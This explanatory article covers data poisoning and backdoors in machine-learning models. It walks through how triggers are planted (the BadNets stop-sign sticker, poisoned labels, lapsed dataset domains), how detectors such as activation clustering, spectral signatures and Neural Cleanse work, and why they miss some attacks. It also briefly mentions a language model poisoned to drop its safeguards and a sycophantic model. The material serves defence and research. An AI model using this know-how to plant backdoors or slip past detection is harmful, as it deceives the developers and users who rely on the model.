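# Detecting interference in machine-learning models: why data poisoning and backdoors are hard to identify

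## What interference in a model is, and why a trained model hides it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Interference in a model is a deliberate, unauthorised change to its data, training, files or settings that alters its behaviour. For example, an outsider might add doctored pictures to those a company uses to train an image classifier, or an employee might replace the finished model file with another. Investigators can look for similar sabotage in ordinary software by reading the code, but a model's fitted numbers are much harder to interpret.

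*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how attackers wrote a secret password into the firewall code of the company Juniper Networks. It went unnoticed for two years because it looked like ordinary debugging code. Once someone looked at the right line, they could tell what it did, but a trained model has no such line to read.

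### How training turns examples into weights

Take a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of object. Its designers choose an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions (with a few simple non-linear steps in between) that turns the pixel values of a photograph into ten scores, one per kind. The multipliers are the weights. They start out random, so the scores start out as nonsense. Training then repeats a single step, often many thousands of times. The training program runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the scores lie from the labels. It works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight accordingly:

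$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. The procedure is gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares the weights to knobs. The engineer picks the architecture, the data and the loss, and a numerical optimiser turns all the knobs.

A single training update can change a model's behavior a great deal. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained a small network to sort satellite pictures into six types of land cover and checked it after every update. Between the third update and the fourth, accuracy on pictures kept out of training jumped from 35.6% to 76.6%. The improvement came from small changes to more than 120,000 numbers in the network, not from anyone writing a rule about trees or water.

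### Why nobody can read a weight like a line of code

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in the field try to recover those mechanisms by taking trained networks apart. This work is slow, for reasons that also affect the search for sabotage.

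A weight of −0.031 has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on the numbers that reach it from earlier layers and on what later layers do with the product. Its position in the file also means little, because swapping two neurons (the units that add up weighted inputs) within a layer, together with all their connections, changes the file but not what the network computes. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of language models on network weights, describes such symmetries as one of the things that people who study weights have to deal with. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings, so a defender cannot simply keep a list of bad numbers as antivirus companies do with malicious code.

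Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers looked for neurons that each represent a single idea, but found neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Networks also don't necessarily use the features a person would. For example, image models have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model could interpret some of what a network's weights encode. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined the raw weights of a small game-playing network and identified the game. Given two language models, one of them sycophantic (inclined to flatter its user), it could not tell from the weights alone which one was sycophantic. It succeeded when it was allowed to inspect attention patterns, which come from running the models.

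Ahmed, who summarises that work, then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run them. Claude did local arithmetic correctly. For example, it inferred from the stored statistics that one network had received about three updates, and training had stopped after three. But it was often wrong about what the weights meant. It mistook a network that classified satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes of another network to different output positions, Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted.

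These were mostly single runs of one model, and systems trained specifically to read weights do better. Ahmed cites one that simulates small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also reports that frontier models can read input layers, the part of a network closest to recognisable data. But Ahmed's networks had only about 125,000 weights each. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a US intelligence research programme on hidden functions in models. It describes test models with up to 9 billion weights, some 70,000 times as many as Ahmed's.

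This difficulty makes white-box access less useful. An examiner with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as the customer of an online service does. White-box access adds the weights and, in some studies, the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines both terms from the attacker's perspective and includes the training data in white-box knowledge. TrojAI concentrated on examiners who have a finished model but know little or nothing about its training data.

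### Poisoned data, backdoors and accidents that resemble them

A model's weights come from its training examples, so someone can change the model by changing the examples. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. In Lohn's simplest case, a data collector relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet". Gradient descent fits the model to the false label just as it would to a true one, so the trained model becomes more likely to classify that jet as a passenger aircraft.

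A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input pattern, phrase or condition. Some authors, including Reese and colleagues, prefer the word trojan. In a demonstration Lohn describes, a language system judged reviews normally, but gave the attackers' chosen verdict when the text contained an odd letter combination such as "cf". Triggers can also look ordinary. Reese and colleagues mention a red car in a picture and a prompt indicating that the year is 2024.

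Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, but either can occur without the other. The relabelled jet is a case of poisoning that needs no added trigger, and an attacker can insert a backdoor even when the training data is clean by editing the model's weights or architecture directly.

A clean model is one that nobody has interfered with, but it can still misbehave. A natural vulnerability is a weakness that a clean model learned by accident and that can act like a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found at least one in each of 56 models they downloaded from the internet. In one of them, the word "tomatoes" could flip the model's verdict on 90% of the film reviews in two test collections. They trace such weaknesses mainly to what the datasets happened to contain. The image models came from official or popular repositories,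 so tampering across the whole set seems very unlikely, but it is still an assumption that each model is clean.

### Where interference can get in

The development pipeline goes from data collection through training, fine-tuning and packaging to deployment. Hardly any developer does all of it alone. Lohn gives the example of Google's engineers, who realised in 2016 that they could cut the code of the company's translation product from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines depended on TensorFlow, a shared software library of 2.5 million lines, and on large stores of data and long computer runs.

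Lohn sorts what developers borrow into libraries, datasets and pretrained models. A pretrained model is a network that someone else has trained and that a developer adapts with a little further training, called fine-tuning. All three save enormous effort but can pass their flaws on to whatever developers build with them. Pretrained models are the hardest to check because they do not always come with their training data, and a dishonest supplier could attach a clean dataset that it did not use in training.

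Every stage leaves room for sabotage and for blunder, and the symptom can be the same:

| Stage | Interference | Honest mistake | Shared symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | An outsider plants material on web pages that feed a dataset | Collectors gather cow pictures taken almost only on grass | The model reacts to an irrelevant feature |
| Labelling | An insider labels fighter jets as passenger jets | A labeller confuses two aircraft | The model keeps mistaking one class for another |
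| Libraries | A contributor slips a flaw into shared code | A programmer writes the same flaw by accident | Some inputs reach the model in distorted form |
| Training | An employee alters the training code | An engineer starts the run with a wrong setting | The model fails on some kinds of input |
| Fine-tuning | A supplier provides a base model with a backdoor | A supplier provides a base model with an unnoticed shortcut | The adapted model inherits the fault |
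| Packaging | An attacker swaps the file on a download site | A maintainer uploads an old version under the new name | The model differs from the one its developers tested |
| Deployment | An insider rewrites the model's standing instructions | An operator installs a faulty configuration | Behaviour changes while the weights stay the same |

An attacker could plausibly interfere with a model while its training data is being collected. Reese and colleagues recount that parts of some large datasets are hosted at web addresses whose registrations lapse, so a stranger can buy an address and control material that developers still download and trust. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, points to manipulations of Wikipedia and of the training collection LAION. It also describes the Russian-linked Pravda network, which places manipulated content where developers may later scrape it.

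To illustrate the risk from software libraries, Lohn shows a picture that looks like the Georgetown campus at full size but turns into a triceratops when software shrinks it to the 299 × 299 pixels that one well-known classifier requires. The flaw is in the shrinking code and was presumably an honest mistake by its programmers, but an attacker could still exploit it.

A swapped file should be the easiest interference to detect, because a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, can reveal that someone has altered it. But Lohn found in 2021 that machine-learning libraries generally did not check hashes, and those that did often used MD5, a method that had been broken for 15 years. Provenance tools are meant to close this gap by keeping a verifiable record of where data and model files came from and every change to them.

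It is hard to say how often anyone exploits these openings. According to Reese and colleagues, most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. Researchers who tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. That result is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how reliable the detectors are.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

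Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test examples kept out of training. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning usually shows up in the standard metrics when it degrades a model's overall performance, whereas targeted and backdoor poisoning affect only a small set of inputs.

A little arithmetic shows how faint the trace is. Let $a$ be the accuracy on ordinary inputs, $p$ the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and $s$ the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Suppose that the planted behaviour is always an error, and that the model otherwise does as well on triggered inputs as on any others. The measured accuracy is then

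$$(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-s)\,a = a\,(1-ps).$$

If no test example contains the trigger, $p$ is zero, and even a backdoor that works every time doesn't lower the test score. If one input in a million contains it, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a single error would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Adding more tests helps little unless the tester can guess the trigger. Even a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Reese and colleagues judge that traditional detection is also computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle.

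### Function, origin and intent

Suppose a tester happens to discover that the word "tomatoes" makes a model classify good reviews as bad. This shows that the model has an unintended function, but not where in the pipeline the function entered or whether someone put it there deliberately.

Reese and colleagues write that when a network consistently misclassifies some category of input, it can be difficult to tell whether the network contains a trojan or was just badly trained. Such false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and the competing teams had to build filters against them. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished model, also make trojans harder to identify, because they can produce much the same behaviour in a model that nobody poisoned.

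The origin of the behaviour remains uncertain because different causes can produce it. Hostile reviews in the scraped text, a mislabelled batch, a flawed base model or a direct edit to the weights could each make the model associate "tomatoes" with a bad verdict, and the finished weights don't record which training example changed which weight. To trace the cause, an investigator needs dataset versions, training code and file histories. Lohn considers it "virtually impossible" for anyone building on shared components to find out who shaped them all.

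Even perfect records of origin would not establish intent. Suppose they lead to one batch of reviews with wrong labels. A saboteur and a careless contractor could have delivered the same file, and training on it with the same code and random settings can produce identical weights. No test of the model could then tell the two cases apart. An investigator might do so with evidence about the people involved, such as their instructions, their messages to one another, and any attempt to conceal the change. Vassilev and colleagues leave honest design flaws out of their taxonomy, which is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but an investigator can make that distinction only after establishing intent.

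Interference can also be intentional yet have little effect on how a model functions. In an experiment that Reese and colleagues review, researchers poisoned a language model's early training text to produce four different effects. Three measurably survived the later training that makes such models safe and helpful. The fourth, making the model drop its safeguards, persisted less strongly, even though the researchers had planted it deliberately and knew exactly where.

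## A traffic-sign classifier with a planted trigger, and the first detectors

One of the earliest backdoors in a neural network was in a traffic-sign classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained it to recognise American signs normally, but to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers published three detectors that caught backdoors of this kind: activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. The attack and the detectors are old, and the networks were tiny by current standards, but later detectors still borrow from them.

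### The stop-sign experiment

The imagined victim is a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The customer chooses the architecture, holds back some labelled pictures, and accepts the finished model if it does well enough on them. The attacker therefore has to fit the backdoor into that architecture without lowering the model's score on pictures the attacker never sees.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures from a US traffic-sign collection, with the signs grouped into three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they copied training pictures of stop signs, added the trigger to the signs, labelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a network on the original and altered pictures together.

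| Model | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three models would probably have passed a check of overall accuracy, and the flower model scored slightly higher than the honestly trained model. The bomb model's results look more suspicious on speed-limit signs, where its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. But a customer who outsources training usually has no honestly trained model to compare with, and low accuracy on one class could also come from an ordinary training problem.

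The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the backdoor did not require a digitally added sticker.

Gu and colleagues compared the backdoored network's internal activity on pictures with and without the trigger, and found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. This comparison required knowing the trigger, so they suggested that an examiner who didn't know it might look for parts of a network that stay inactive during ordinary testing. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, were sceptical of a defence based on a similar idea. They pointed out that nothing in gradient descent pushes a network to use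 separate neurons for normal work and the backdoor.

The backdoor also survived some retraining. Gu and colleagues simulated a developer who downloads the backdoored American model and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining only the last layers. The developer uses only clean pictures, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, against 72.7% for a model adapted from the clean baseline. With the trigger present, the first model's accuracy fell to 61.6%. The second model's fell only to 70.2%, so the sticker explains little of the drop just by covering part of the sign.

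Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained such models in practice. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, offered 39. Twenty-two of the pages linked from the repository gave no hash for the model file. On another page, the file did not match its published hash. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the file but forgotten to update the hash. That seems likely, but a malicious swap would have left the same mismatch, and the page's revision history did not show which had happened.

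### Finding poison in the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Checking thousands of pictures by eye is slow and unreliable, so two methods from 2018 use the trained network to sort them.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the observation that a network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. It labels a poisoned stop sign the same way because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. This difference should show up in the activations, the numbers that neurons output for a given input. Activation clustering looks for it as follows:

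1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run each training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the records by class.
4. Compress each record to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are very many dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each record to the nearer one.
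6. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The last step is difficult because k-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide whether a class was poisoned, one of which was to compare the sizes of the clusters. If 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. But some clean classes split 70 to 30, so a large share of poisoned examples could look much like natural variation.

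They also computed a silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters separate. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlapped. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. The new network has not learned the trigger, so it should classify poisoned stop signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that the new network classified under their given label by the number it placed in the most common other class. They treated a cluster as poisoned if this ratio was below 1. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. One drawback is that the test requires training a second network.

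When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poison, clustering the network's internal activity sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found all the poison in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse".

An examiner can then look at the suspect cluster. One cluster of images labelled as speed-limit signs consisted of stop signs with a note stuck on them. In the film reviews, a cluster of 479 reviews labelled negative shared the strange signature and words such as "good" and "fun". This is fairly strong evidence of a deliberate change, because a careless labeller may confuse two signs but is unlikely to do so only when the same note is on them. An examiner can't tell from the cluster who made the change, though, and a researcher might have prepared the examples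 for a security test.

These attacks used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of the class under attack. Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work on the traffic signs at 10% or less, so we can learn little from their results about sparser poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clean and poisoned examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle.

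Tao and colleagues also tested the silhouette score on the natural vulnerabilities they had found in downloaded models. They compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images carrying a trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. A high score is therefore weak evidence of poisoning if the examiner has no trustworthy data to show what is normal.

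### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked at activations but replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of activations that example $x_i$ produces in a late layer, and $\hat R$ the average of these lists over all examples with the same label. Subtracting the average gives the centred representations, which form the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of that matrix, $v$, is the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

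$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

To see why poison should score highly, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison and that $\Delta$ is the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. The covariance of the whole class, which describes how its representations spread out, is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

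The last term adds spread only along the line between the two averages. If that term is large enough, $v$ points roughly along this line and the poisoned examples lie far out on it. In one experiment, adding poisoned pictures of cars raised the top singular value for cat pictures from 1,017 to 1,884.

Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Meeting this condition requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5% poison and more than $24\sigma$ apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to tighten it. Still, it suggests that small doses are harder to find because fewer poisoned examples have less influence on the direction of greatest spread.

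The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, deletes 1.5 times that many top-scoring examples from every class, and trains the network again. Tran and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. The filter removed all the poison in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run, where the poison was planes labelled as birds, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A clean network made the same error on 1.2% of the pictures.

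The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, which made the clean examples more varied. But the NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) include the objection that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm.

That objection matters more to an investigator than to a developer. With an upper limit of 250, the procedure deletes 375 pictures from each of ten classes. At most 250 of these 3,750 pictures are poisoned, so at least 14 in every 15 are clean. Accuracy hardly changed in the experiments, so a developer may gladly accept the loss for a safer model. But the procedure would delete just as many pictures from a clean dataset, so an investigator cannot treat deletion alone as evidence of poisoning.

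In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry, tested both methods on CIFAR-10 again and got less encouraging results. In one attack, which altered the pictures and labels in 1.5% of the training set, the undefended model correctly classified only 19.9% of pictures with the trigger. With activation clustering the figure was 19.7%, and with spectral signatures it was 31.0%. Accuracy on clean pictures was above 85% in each case, so most of the backdoor was still there.

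Spectral signatures did much better against an attack that left the labels correct, raising accuracy on triggered pictures from 41.9% to 85.6%. Khaddaj and colleagues used their own implementation, a different network and different amounts of poison, so the poor results don't refute the 2018 ones, but they show that success against one simple backdoor doesn't reliably predict success against another. Researchers have kept adapting the method despite these results. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

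### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Both methods need the training data. Xiang and colleagues point out that the user of a phone app has no access to it, and that the owner of an old system may have lost it. They treat these cases separately, as post-training detection, in which the examiner has the finished model and some clean examples from elsewhere.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the first methods for this situation. A small sticker is enough to make a classifier with a backdoor label any kind of picture a speed-limit sign, whereas a clean classifier should need a fairly large alteration. Neural Cleanse therefore measures the smallest alteration that makes the classifier assign each label to pictures of every kind, and looks for a label that needs an unusually small one. This is a form of trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern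 that makes a model misbehave.

The alteration has two parts. A pattern $p$ gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$ gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the pattern covers the original. An altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

For each label $t$, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures. Here $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier assigns label $t$ to the altered pictures. The mask size $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it so that more than 99% of the pictures still ended up with label $t$. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes the mask and pattern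 while the model's weights stay fixed.

This produces one mask size per label. To decide whether one of them is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{median absolute deviation}}$$

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. It is less sensitive to a few extreme values than the standard deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes the two comparable when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

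Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method was less precise about which labels were infected. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right label and 23 others. In another that recognised 2,622 people, it flagged one extra label.

Wang and colleagues consider these false positives harmless, because the extra labels really are easier to reach and a developer can repair them while losing less than 1% in accuracy. That is reasonable if the goal is a safer model, but it would be a serious mistake to count each of the 24 flagged labels as an act of sabotage.

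A reconstructed trigger can also differ from the attacker's. In the digit model, the attacker's white square had a size of 16 and the reconstruction had a size of 12, in the same place. In one of the face models, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the picture. It activated the backdoor but didn't look like the attacker's trigger, so an investigator comparing it with images on a suspect's computer would have found no match.

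An approximate trigger was enough to repair the models. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each model on clean pictures, adding the reconstructed trigger to some of them but keeping the correct labels. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models.

### How a clean model can raise the alarm

An invented example shows how the anomaly index works. Suppose that a classifier has ten labels and that the search finds masks of these sizes:

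88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 102, 104, 107, 110 and 20.

The median is 98.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5, 10.5, 11.5 and 78.5, so the median absolute deviation is 6. The index of the last label is

$$\frac{|20 - 98.5|}{1.4826 \times 6} = \frac{78.5}{8.90} \approx 8.8,$$

far above the threshold of 2. The label with a mask of 88 scores only about 1.2.

If the last label's mask size were 75 instead of 20, the median and the median absolute deviation would stay the same, and the label would score $23.5/8.90 \approx 2.6$. Neural Cleanse would still flag it, even though its mask would be only about a quarter smaller than the median, because the other nine sizes happen to lie close together. This could happen without a planted trigger. The class might have a distinctive feature that is easy to imitate, or the search might have found an unusually efficient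 pattern.

If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. A clean model with ten independent labels would then have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes needn't follow this distribution, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the handful of clean models that Wang and colleagues tested. But when Xiang and colleagues ran it with its default settings on 25 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, it wrongly flagged four, a false positive rate of 16%, which is close to the estimate.

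They also tested three groups of 25 classifiers with backdoors. Their triggers were too faint for people to notice easily, and in two of the groups the poison came from a single class of pictures. They compared Neural Cleanse with five variants of a method of their own:

| Group of classifiers | Flagged by default Neural Cleanse | Flagged by the method of Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 36% | 92–100% |
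| Whole-image trigger, one source class | 16% | 92% |
| Whole-image trigger, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 16% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse did badly on backdoors with one source class because it looks for a single pattern that works on pictures from every other class. If the planted trigger works only on cars, a pattern that also works on birds and ships has to be larger, so the infected label no longer stands out. Changing the settings did not solve the problem. One version caught 56% and 64% of the classifiers in these two groups but also flagged 28% of the clean ones.

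The BadNets stop-sign attack also had one source class, since Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs. Their classifier had just three labels, so Neural Cleanse would have only three mask sizes to compare. The method would therefore probably have missed this backdoor, which helped to inspire it.

Xiang and colleagues instead examine every ordered pair of classes, which gives 90 comparisons for ten classes. For each pair, they search for a small change that makes the classifier assign at least 80% of the pictures in one class to the other. They then estimate how the sizes of these changes would be distributed without an attack, and calculate how improbable the most extreme one is. Wang and colleagues had also suggested searching by pairs, and had tried it successfully on one digit classifier. The results in the table probably make Xiang and colleagues' method look better than it is, because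 they ran the tests themselves, on the kind of faint trigger they designed it to detect.

Working with pairs of classes creates another source of false alarms. A clean classifier may already mistake some cars for trucks, so a small change is enough to make it misclassify most of the rest. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the size of change equivalent to the existing confusion and adding it to the measured size. The correction can account only for errors that appear on ordinary pictures, so a natural vulnerability that only a particular pattern exposes would still look like a backdoor.

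An investigator may correctly detect a backdoor in a model but be wrong about which inputs the attacker meant to affect. Xiang and colleagues found that a trigger planted for one class often worked on similar classes too. In some cases, their method identified the right target class but the wrong source class.

Other researchers tried to detect backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) fed a network test patterns learned for this purpose and looked for signs of a backdoor in its output.

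### What the detectors depend on

Activation clustering and spectral signatures require the training data, and they work only if poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones by the network's internal activity. Neural Cleanse doesn't need the training data, but it does need the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled pictures. It also assumes that the trigger is small and works on pictures of any class, and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this type also assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the picture.

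These conditions were reasonable for stickers on traffic signs, but attackers need not meet them, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe later attacks that didn't. Trigger inversion was not tested at large scale until the TrojAI programme. More fundamentally, there is now a proof that poisoned examples need not be outliers, which undermines the assumption that poison stands out.

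## Two proofs about backdoors that cannot be detected

Detectors built for stickers on traffic signs look for something unusual, such as a separate cluster of activations or a label that is too easy to reach. Two later results suggest that an attacker can sometimes leave nothing unusual to find. Khaddaj and colleagues use examples to argue this for poisoned training data, and their theorems concern the detection method they propose in response. A group of cryptographers proved it for certain finished models.

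### One dataset, two histories

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept all the labels correct. After training on these pictures, a network was more likely to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. This is a working backdoor, but cats in hats also appear in ordinary photo collections.

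Some triggers are natural vulnerabilities that nobody planted, like the word "tomatoes" in the film reviews. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

An invented example shows why this is a problem for detection. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of cats, that 50 of the cats wear hats, and that no other animal does. The collectors may have scraped a website that sells pet costumes, or an attacker may have added those 50 pictures so that the model would associate hats with cats. If the files are the same either way, a program that examines only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't flag the attack without also flagging the innocent dataset.

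Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For a dataset $S$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid\text{attack})}{P(S\mid\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}.$$

To calculate the first fraction on the right, an investigator has to know how often this many cats would wear hats in a dataset nobody had tampered with. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal description of how image datasets are distributed. Every detector must therefore assume something about normal data or about the attack. Spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse both do, and other methods assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones.

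The argument applies to a program that has only the dataset. A download log or an older copy of the files might show which of the two histories is true. Many triggers, such as stickers on stop signs labelled as speed limits, are also much less ambiguous than a hat. So the argument rules out a universal detector that needs no assumptions, but a detector with good assumptions may still work well.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

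Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attacker's own goal. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with the feature, when its training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

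Adding one training photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's accuracy on that breed, while adding one with grass in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples.

The reasoning is that a model trained without poison ignores the trigger, so $g(0)$ is low. If the attack works, $g$ is high once all the poison is in the training set, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature could be stronger, but then it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker of the two. That makes sense for a developer who wants a safe model, but an investigator who uses the method is searching for the most influential feature, whether or not anyone planted it.

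The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how training examples affect one another:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each example $i$, fit a linear formula that predicts how well a network does on $i$ from the list of examples in its training half. The weight $w_{ij}$ estimates how much example $j$ helps with example $i$.
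3. Search for a group of examples that help one another far more than outsiders help them.
4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes, and give high scores to examples that often end up in the group.
5. Delete the top-scoring tenth of the dataset and train a new network on the rest.

For a group $G$ of $p$ examples in a dataset of $n$, the estimated strength is

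$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}w_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}w_{ij}\Big).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the poisoned examples have a higher value than any other group of the same size if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough. An exact search for this group takes too long, so the program starts with a random group and improves it by swapping examples in and out. The proof doesn't guarantee that this shortcut finds the right group.

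They tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with poison in 1.5% to 10% of the pictures. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 16% to 99%. After deletion and retraining, it was below 4% in every case, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning, got the rate lower in six of the eight cases but left it at 10% and 26% in the other two.

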